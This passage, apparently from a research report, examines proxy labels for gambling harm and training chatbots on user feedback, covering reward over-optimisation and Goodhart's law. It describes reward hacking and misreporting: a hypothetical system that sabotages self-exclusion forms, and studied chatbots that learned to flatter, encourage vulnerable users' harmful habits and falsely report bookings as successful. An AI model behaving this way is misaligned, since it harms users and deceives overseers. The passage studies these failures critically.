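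An old set of records from the betting site bwin is the closest thing the field has had to a benchmark. It covers only one operator, and its usual label is whether customers gave gambling problems as their reason for closing an account. Any new benchmark also needs a label. Ghaharian and colleagues consider questionnaires more reliable than self-exclusion, but note that a person's PGSI score can change over time. They would like operators to repeat the questionnaire so that developers can test whether a model predicts who will develop a problem and who will recover.

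They propose several benchmarks instead of a single label, each with a clear and repeatable rule for deciding who is at risk. Labels from staff who can't explain their reasoning would not qualify. Using several benchmarks is sensible, but it lets a vendor advertise whichever result looks best. With the error rates estimated earlier from PwC's survey, a perfect detector of harm would have an AUROC of only about 0.61 on a self-exclusion benchmark, and a model that predicts who uses safety tools could score higher. Attaching several labels to the same customers and publishing every model's results on all of them would make selective reporting much harder to hide.

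Spain's gambling regulator has a legal mandate to create one detection model for all licensed operators, so the choice of label may soon matter even more there. If that model's label misses a group of people, every operator will miss them too.

### Scoring the model against a second measure

Researchers often check one proxy against another. McAuliffe, Louderback and colleagues (2022) evaluated nine "Markers of Harm" that a group of gambling companies had committed to using, and compared customers' scores with account closure. Most customers never scored high enough to trigger an intervention. Delfabbro and colleagues found that checks against the PGSI are rarer.

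A second measure is more useful when its errors and the training label's errors have different causes. The PGSI questionnaire is a reasonable choice for testing a model trained on self-exclusion. If the model was trained on the PGSI, another questionnaire adds less, because a person who hides her debts on one form will probably hide them on the next. A clinical interview, or debt records that customers agree to share, would be a stronger check.

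Medical diagnoses are another option. *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data* found eight studies that used diagnoses of pathological gambling from patient registries, though these usually identified fewer people than surveys did. A diagnosis can help confirm that a flagged customer has a problem, but the lack of one is poor evidence that a customer is well. The review also notes that the PGSI was never meant to measure harm, and that none of the studies it covers used the questionnaires designed to do so.

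A second measure can also make a model look better. Of the 65 people the logistic regression flagged, 50 counted as false alarms because they had scored below 8. If interviews showed that ten of those 50 had played down a serious problem, the model's precision would rise from 23% to 38%.

A model can do well on the whole sample but badly for one group, and comparing accuracy across groups is a poor way to check for this. Auer and Griffiths report that their random forest was 82% accurate for both men and women and between 85% and 89% accurate in every age group, and they call this stable. But the same model found only three of 29 problem gamblers, so it could be about equally accurate for every group while missing most of the problem gamblers in each. The age figures also can't come from the same test as the overall accuracy of 82%, since an average can't be lower than all of its parts.

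The comparison that exposed the flaw in the American health algorithm would work better. An operator could use the second measure to compare casino players and sports bettors who have the same risk score. If the sports bettors are in more trouble, the model underestimates their risk, and the operator is probably leaving some of them without help.

To estimate recall within ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 people with a gambling problem in each group. At a 3% base rate, finding them means giving the second measure to about 3,200 customers per group. The researcher can reduce that number by sampling a larger share of customers with high risk scores and weighting the results to match the site's real mix of customers. The sample still needs enough customers with low scores to show whom the model missed.

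## Turning the label into a reward

A developer can train a predictor on a proxy label. A developer can also use the label as a reward, which means training an AI system to take whatever actions lead to a favorable label.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

For chatbots, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these comparisons.
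2. The developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that predicts people's choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
3. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.
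4. The third step repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot.

The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence. A divergence of 2 means the trained chatbot is typically about seven times (e²) as likely to give its answers as the original was.

If the labels describe single cases, such as a thumbs-up or a self-exclusion, the reward model can be an ordinary classifier that predicts the label. Methods such as DPO don't use a reward model.

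The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training a chatbot with a reward model differs from ordinary training because the chatbot learns from answers it has just written. As the chatbot changes, it starts to write answers unlike any that people compared, but the reward model still has to score them.

The system can also change what causes the label, which a predictor cannot do by itself. A system rewarded for fewer self-exclusions can act on anything that affects them. It could reduce the harm that gambling does, or it could add clicks to the self-exclusion form.

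### Two ways to get fewer labels

In the earlier example of 10,000 gamblers, 1,000 are harmed and 645 self-exclude. Policy A prevents 100 cases of harm. Since 20% of harmed gamblers self-exclude and 4.9% of the others do, Policy A removes 100 × (0.20 − 0.049), or about 15, self-exclusion labels. Policy B makes the self-exclusion form so tedious that half the people who would have used it give up.

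| | Harmed gamblers | Self-exclusions | Labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 645 | 0 |
| Policy A | 900 | 630 | 15 |
| Preventing all harm | 0 | 494 | 151 |
| Policy B | 1,000 | 323 | 322 |

With a reward of one point for each label removed, Policy B scores about twenty times as high as Policy A. Even preventing every case of harm would score less than half as much as Policy B. A much milder version of Policy B, which deterred only one in 43 self-excluders, would score the same as Policy A.

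Policy A is also hard for a training algorithm to detect. Chance alone would typically change the number of self-exclusions by about 24 from one period to the next, so a drop of 15 could easily go undetected.

The earlier correction for labelling errors does not solve this, because it assumes that the error rates stay the same. For Policy B, it gives a harm rate of −11%, which at least shows that something is wrong. But if the policy removed only 10% of the labels, the corrected harm rate would fall from 10% to 5.7%, which looks like a success although nobody is better off.

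Giving the PGSI to a random sample of customers would show that Policy B hadn't reduced harm. Confirming that Policy A had worked would be harder, because distinguishing 9% from 10% by the usual statistical standards takes two samples of about 13,500 people each, more customers than the site has.

### How a system could improve other proxies

Other labels offer similar shortcuts.

| Reward | How to earn it without helping | What would reveal it |
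|---|---|---|
| Fewer self-exclusions | Lengthen the form, or offer a bonus to anyone who opens it | More unfinished forms, or more of the site's customers joining the national register |
| Fewer users leaving | Talk people out of closing their accounts | Asking people who tried to leave, weeks later, whether they are glad they stayed |
| Fewer complaints | Apologise or pay a small refund, but leave the problem alone | The same problem coming back, or continued harm among people who complained |
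| Lower PGSI scores | Ask the questions after a big win, or suggest that chasing losses is normal | An outsider asking the questions at a random time, or bank records |
| Higher average ratings | Drive unhappy users away | Following up everyone who joined in a given month, including those who left |

Some of these actions can be good for people. A customer may have wanted only an apology, and a person about to leave in anger may be glad of a reason to stay. So the developer has to check what happened afterwards as well as what the system did.

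*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model in training kept exploiting this until training collapsed. Developers can easily spot a chatbot that apologises all the time, but one that apologises only to people who are about to complain would be much harder to spot.

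The checks in the last column work because the system has no influence over them. If the developer adds one to the reward, training will reward the system for influencing it too.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, often together.

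In the regressional form, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest score partly picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the true benefit of an answer and the noise in its score are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and both average zero. Then:

Expected benefit = score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of noise)

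If the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected benefit of 2, and one with a score of 8 has an expected benefit of 4. The expected benefit is only half the score, but it still increases with the score.

In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the system into situations where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons people made, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The chatbot then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

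The causal form arises when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' marks without improving their learning. Policy B changes self-exclusions in the same way.

The adversarial kind involves another agent with its own goals. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Policy B is also adversarial if the operator only set the reward and the system came up with the tedious form.

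More accurate labels help with random noise but do little about Policy B. Suppose the label were perfect, so that every harmed gambler self-excluded and nobody else did. Policy A would remove 100 labels, and Policy B would remove 500.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Developers had often seen over-optimisation, but measuring it takes a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with one large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the large model's score for its answers rose at first and then fell.

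One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the true score closely followed this formula:

Gain = d(α − βd)

α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so doubling d from its best value erases the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

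The well-behaved random noise described above can't make the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing drift from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

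Gao and colleagues measured only the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. They acknowledge a second gap, between the labels and what people really want, which matters a great deal for wellbeing.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, so skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. The paper fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score.

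Collecting fresh labels as the system changes helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the true score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that the gains from retraining shrink over successive rounds.

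*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models mathematically how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In the model, the best possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the allowed KL divergence, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't help and may do damage.

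To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the true scores and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score followed the predicted curve closely. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem with more data, because √log M rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons, M, grows 500-fold.

A developer can't detect over-optimisation by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers, because the chatbot wrote those answers before the optimisation began. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats it as well established that a reward model's accuracy on fixed tests is distinct from the performance of a system trained on it.

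### Models that learned whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the reward comes from users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the process.

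The conversations covered therapy-style talks about problems such as gambling and drinking, advice on whether to try something risky, political questions, and travel or event bookings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it to buy more cards, and the trained chatbot called her plan clever.

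In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning these users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged their harmful habits. The other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, while treating everyone else properly.

The descriptions called these users gullible, which might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned even faster. When both groups began with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. The researchers expect these figures to change with the share of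 users who are gameable.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% gameable users. Reading a few conversations might not reveal a difference either. If one user in 50 is gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no gameable users.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm. Making up to 75% of the training data safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings but backfired in the booking setting, where the booking tool always failed and users gave low ratings when told about the error. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but, like Policy B, avoided the low rating without solving the problem.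 It tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

No real users took part in the experiment, and the researchers designed the flaw in the ratings themselves. They reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give ratings like these. That is a fair defence of the claim that targeting can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found similar effects in less serious situations when real people rated the answers.

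Simulated users can have their own quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that AI agents learned to exploit a simulated user whose replies were very predictable. The agents earned high rewards in training but became less robust. More varied replies reduced the problem. Some of what the chatbot learned from Williams and colleagues' simulated users might therefore fail with real people.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with the rest, then compared this gap with the model's size. The table shows the result on a scale from −1, where larger models always have a smaller gap, to +1, where they always have a larger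 one.

| Setting | Correlation between model size and harmful targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on risky actions | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy setting. They told the model it was a therapist, described the users' vulnerability explicitly, and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. After all three changes, the correlation was close to the one for therapy. Larger models seem to respond better to clear signs that they should be careful, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle hints that a user wants approval.

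Safety training provided much of the protection against harm. In the therapy setting, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harm. Asking the user questions also raised ratings, so models could get high ratings without giving harmful answers.

The training method may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst of 160 conversations in each setting, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, and this mostly reinforced what the model already tended to write. Their largest model is also far smaller than today's leading systems, so it is unclear which correlations would hold for those.

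### When the outcome arrives weeks later

A user can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but a change in their wellbeing may take weeks to appear. By then, they may have had 40 conversations with the chatbot, along with a pay rise and a family quarrel that could also have affected their wellbeing. The difficulty of working out which of the chatbot's answers contributed to the change is called the credit assignment problem.

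*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for training chatbots for long-term wellbeing, argues that training tends to follow whichever signal is frequent and easy to get. It describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable and earn a good rating, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

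Delayed outcomes are also noisy. Suppose one style of answer raises wellbeing six weeks later by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 2. Detecting this effect reliably would take about 25,000 users in each of two groups. Even much shorter delays cause problems in training, which became unstable when Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over conversations of up to ten turns.

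Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal, described here from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores each answer for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. The second is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The third compares whole series of conversations by how they turned out, for example by how much the users regretted their decisions. The first two give faster feedback, but each adds another proxy that somebody has to check against real outcomes.

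Potential-based shaping (Ng et al., 1999) makes a value model safer to use. The system gets a small reward when the predicted outcome improves and a penalty when it gets worse. Suppose the value model predicts a follow-up score of 5 before the first session, 4 after it and 6 after the second, and the user's actual score six weeks later is 7. The system gets −1 for the first session, +2 for the second and the remaining 7 − 6 = +1 at the follow-up.

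The total is 2, which is the final score minus the first prediction. Since the chatbot couldn't influence the first prediction, it can increase the total only by raising the final score. If the value model had wrongly predicted 9 after the first session, the rewards would have been +4, −3 and +1, which also add up to 2. A poor value model can slow learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most.

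This guarantee depends on the final step. If the user never answers the follow-up and the developer uses the last prediction as the outcome, the chatbot can earn reward by raising the value model's prediction. Shaping also can't correct a bad final measure, as Anderson and colleagues point out. If the follow-up is a questionnaire and the chatbot can steer the answers, shaping will help it learn to do so sooner.

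### When a noisy reward is good enough

Every reward is a proxy to some extent, and training on people's preferences has made chatbots much more useful. Anderson and colleagues agree that this training works well when people can judge an answer immediately, as with a summary or code. A noisy reward can also help with wellbeing, but only under certain conditions.

The most important condition is that the system can't change the label's error rates. As before, c and d are the self-exclusion rates of harmed and unharmed customers, and π is the share harmed. The expected share who self-exclude is then d + (c − d)π. If the system can change only π, fewer labels mean less harm, however noisy the label is. A system that only sets default deposit limits might come close to this. One that also designs the self-exclusion page can lower c and d, which reduces the number of labels without reducing harm.

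Aouad and colleagues tested errors that a system can't easily exploit. They changed 33.6% of their labels at random, mostly where the two answers were about equally good, and the gain still grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted. Random errors like these don't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas the simulated users who rewarded encouragement did, so collecting more of their ratings would only have strengthened the chatbot's tendency to encourage.

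Very large errors also have to be rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest-scoring options.

Limiting the optimisation reduces the risk from rare errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 manipulates the user and always gets the highest score. If the chatbot writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, that answer will be manipulative about 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 63%.

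*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar argument about much more capable systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes will do worse than one that acts with no information. Specifying a safe proxy would take an impractical amount of information, but limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

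It is hard to know when to stop training, because the reward can keep rising after the true benefit has peaked. The developer therefore needs a separate reference measure during training, but even this can mislead if the developer looks only at the average. Suppose training improves wellbeing by one point for 98% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2%. The average rises by 0.58 points, so a developer who stops only when the average falls would keep training.

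## What happened when chatbots were trained or measured on user signals

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used such ratings to help decide whether to launch the model, which it began withdrawing four days after the launch started. This is an unusually well-documented case of training a chatbot on a user signal and getting a bad result. Most of the other evidence comes from studies that measured a signal without training anything on it. These studies can show whether a signal tracks wellbeing, but not how far a chatbot would drift if its training rewarded that signal.

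### Ratings as a reward

The April update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each signal shapes the model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

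A small change in the weights of the training signals can reverse which answer is favored. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on ratings, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. At 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Several changes that each look harmless can add up to a reversal like this.

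Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it went ahead because of the positive user results.

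If people give higher ratings to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in a user test, so the test could hardly have caught the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same weakness in the American health algorithm, which did well when tested against the label it was trained to predict. OpenAI overruled the testers, whose impressions were the only warning that didn't depend on users' approval.

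It is unclear how much of the damage came from the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, OpenAI reversed all the changes at once, and it published no comparison of the model with and without the new signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback, but also describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. The April signal may therefore have been a new use of data that OpenAI was already using in some other way.

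Among gambling labels, a complaint is the closest to a thumbs-down. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so its precision may be good. Its recall, like that of complaints, depends on the user noticing the harm. Allan Brooks had no reason to click thumbs-down while he believed what ChatGPT told him. The comparison doesn't extend to the thumbs-up. Ruth's gambling site has no label for her when she doesn't complain, but a user who is pleased with a harmful answer can give the company a positive label, and training on it makes similar answers more likely.

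### Ratings set beside the conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings of their conversations with Claude against the content of those conversations. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for three ways a conversation might leave a person worse off: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person believes or values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm, which another Claude model, Opus 4.5, rated as none, mild, moderate or severe.

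Severe potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. For beliefs, it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate at about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

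The researchers took the ratings from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups with the average for the whole sample.

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
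| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The results in the middle column are a problem for training on raw ratings. The pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code. But the study can't show that users would have rated a more careful answer lower, because no user saw two answers to the same message.

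The right-hand column seems more encouraging, and Anthropic reads it as a gap between how people see these conversations at the time and how they see them afterwards. That is plausible, but the result is partly true by definition. The main signs that a user had acted against their values were expressions of regret, such as telling Claude that it had made them do stupid things, and somebody who has just typed that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The column also omits users who sent a message Claude had drafted, regretted it and never came back.

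The row for beliefs is more informative, because a person can show signs of having adopted a false belief without regretting it. In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still held the belief, so the ratings stayed high in the cases where users were least able to judge the harm.

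Selection may explain some of the difference in ratings. Anthropic warns that people who leave ratings may not be typical, and that they probably rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with both ordinary and highly affirming conversations. If 1% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, 60% of the ratings will be thumbs-ups. If the affirming conversations move 2% of satisfied users to leave a rating, while the rate for dissatisfied users stays at 1%, thumbs-ups for those conversations rise to 75% even though the share of satisfied users is the same.

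The reference measure is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe". The AI's ratings also miss whatever the person left out of the conversation. The nearest gambling label, a psychologist's ratings of a gambler's chats, has the same problem. But a chatbot transcript includes the product's own behaviour, so a reader can see that Claude confirmed a delusion, whereas Ruth's chat with customer service may not mention the games at all.

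Ratings are also a poor way to track harm over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or people may have left fewer ratings about plain mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

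None of this shows that Anthropic trained Claude on raw thumbs ratings. To study training more directly, the researchers tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting from more answers did not much change how often the selected answer was disempowering.

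Unlike the raw ratings, this preference model didn't favour disempowering answers, but it didn't penalise them either. Training on it would leave Claude about as disempowering as before, at least on these prompts. The AI grader sometimes judged answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them, which would tend to hide a preference in either direction.

### People who preferred to hear that they were right

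Unlike a sample of ratings, an experiment can show how sycophancy affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the position of someone who had posted about a dispute on a Reddit forum and whom its users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

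The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first study | Imagined dispute, second study | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
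| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got sycophantic replies became surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, but rated the replies higher. When asked to write to the other person in the dispute, about 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic ones. A warmer tone made no clear difference to people's judgements, and neither did telling them that a human had written the reply.

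The effects are smaller in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore measures the difference between the effects of approval and condemnation. Some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would have been with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that users often took neutral answers as approval.

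Willingness to apologise is also a proxy for wellbeing, and a doubtful one in the live chat. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. This is less of a problem in the imagined disputes, because the forum had reached a verdict, but those participants had no real relationship to lose. All participants answered straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether people later reconciled.

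The experiment is much stronger evidence about ratings, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots. Their preference for flattery was small. The published margin of error suggests that quality ratings in the live chat had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would give the higher rating only about 59% of the time.

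Training can turn this slight preference into consistent behavior. If a reward model learned from comparisons that split 59 to 41 in favor of the sycophantic answer, it would score that answer about 0.36 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. A system that always picks the higher-scoring answer would then choose the sycophantic one every time, even though 41% of people preferred the other.

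Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 existing chatbots take the user's side, and report that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One of the three sets of prompts consisted of 2,000 forum posts selected because the community had blamed the writer. The chatbots sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. Because the human rate on this set was zero, the 49% figure appears to be an average difference in percentage points.

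On the other two sets, the figures leave out every answer that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical chatbot, that left 885 of 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour. In the earlier version of the paper, chatbots still affirmed users more than humans did when the researchers counted the omitted answers in different ways, so the direction of the result looks sound. The version of GPT-4o tested came out before the April 2025 update, so sycophancy was not confined to that update. But the researchers did not train any of the models, so the result doesn't show what caused the sycophancy.

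These quality ratings closely resemble bettors' satisfaction with their gambling in the Australian survey. That satisfaction helped to predict PGSI scores, because less satisfied bettors tended to have more problems. In Cheng's experiments, however, satisfaction rose as people's judgement got worse. A bettor who has lost the rent money has a reason to be dissatisfied, but someone whom a chatbot has wrongly told that he owes his sister no apology may not find out for months how the advice hurt him.

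### Advice that people followed

A developer might prefer a signal based on what users do after the conversation, since people who act on a chatbot's advice presumably found it useful. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

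Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions varied among these groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The researchers combined answers to questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction into one wellbeing score. The table shows differences in how much that score had changed by the follow-up. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation near 1.

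| Comparison | Did chance assign people? | Difference in wellbeing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice or hobbies | Yes | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Chatbot had the user's personal details or not | Yes | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Followed the advice or not, advice groups | No | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed the advice or not, hobby group | No | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

A company couldn't conclude from the third row alone that its advice was making people happier, because people who followed a suggestion about their hobby improved at least as much (fourth row). People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want. Users' own ratings have the same weakness, since those who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, whether it concerned a personal problem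 or a hobby.

The first row is the fair comparison, and it shows no benefit from discussing a problem rather than a hobby. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups were slightly worse off (by 0.09) than the hobby group. The paper's abstract calls this a temporary reduction in wellbeing, but its discussion says the conversations temporarily raised wellbeing. These can both be right if everyone felt better at first but the advice groups improved less. Because no group skipped the conversation, the trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot for 20 minutes has any benefit.

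The trial also could not have detected a small benefit from the advice. The share of followers was 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups than in the hobby group. Even if following the advice caused the whole gain of 0.11, this difference would raise the advice groups' average by only 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02, which is well within the margin of error. The result therefore rules out only a large benefit from one conversation.

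Giving the chatbot personal details raised wellbeing slightly, by 0.05, and raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The extra followers can't account for the wellbeing gain, because by the same calculation they would add less than 0.005. Even with personal details, the advice groups did no better than the hobby group.

Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people who got worse, since averages can hide them. In each group, between 6% and 8% of people either moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety or got clearly worse on those questions, with no real difference between groups. Without the hobby group for comparison, a critic could have blamed the advice for all of these cases, and a company could have claimed credit for everyone who recovered.

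The conversations were also safer than ordinary ones because a second AI model checked every answer and replaced those it judged harmful before participants saw them. The study did not aim to recruit people in crisis. Sharma and colleagues cite another randomised trial, by Kirk and colleagues, which also found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health from sustained AI use.

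The wellbeing score is the closest equivalent to the PGSI, but it reflects everything in a person's life, including a new job or a sick parent, so it is much noisier and doesn't identify causes. Researchers can address this by assigning people at random, as Luettgau and colleagues did. A company that surveys its existing users and finds that the heavy users are unhappy learns much less than a gambling operator that finds high PGSI scores among its heavy gamblers.

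### Time spent with the chatbot

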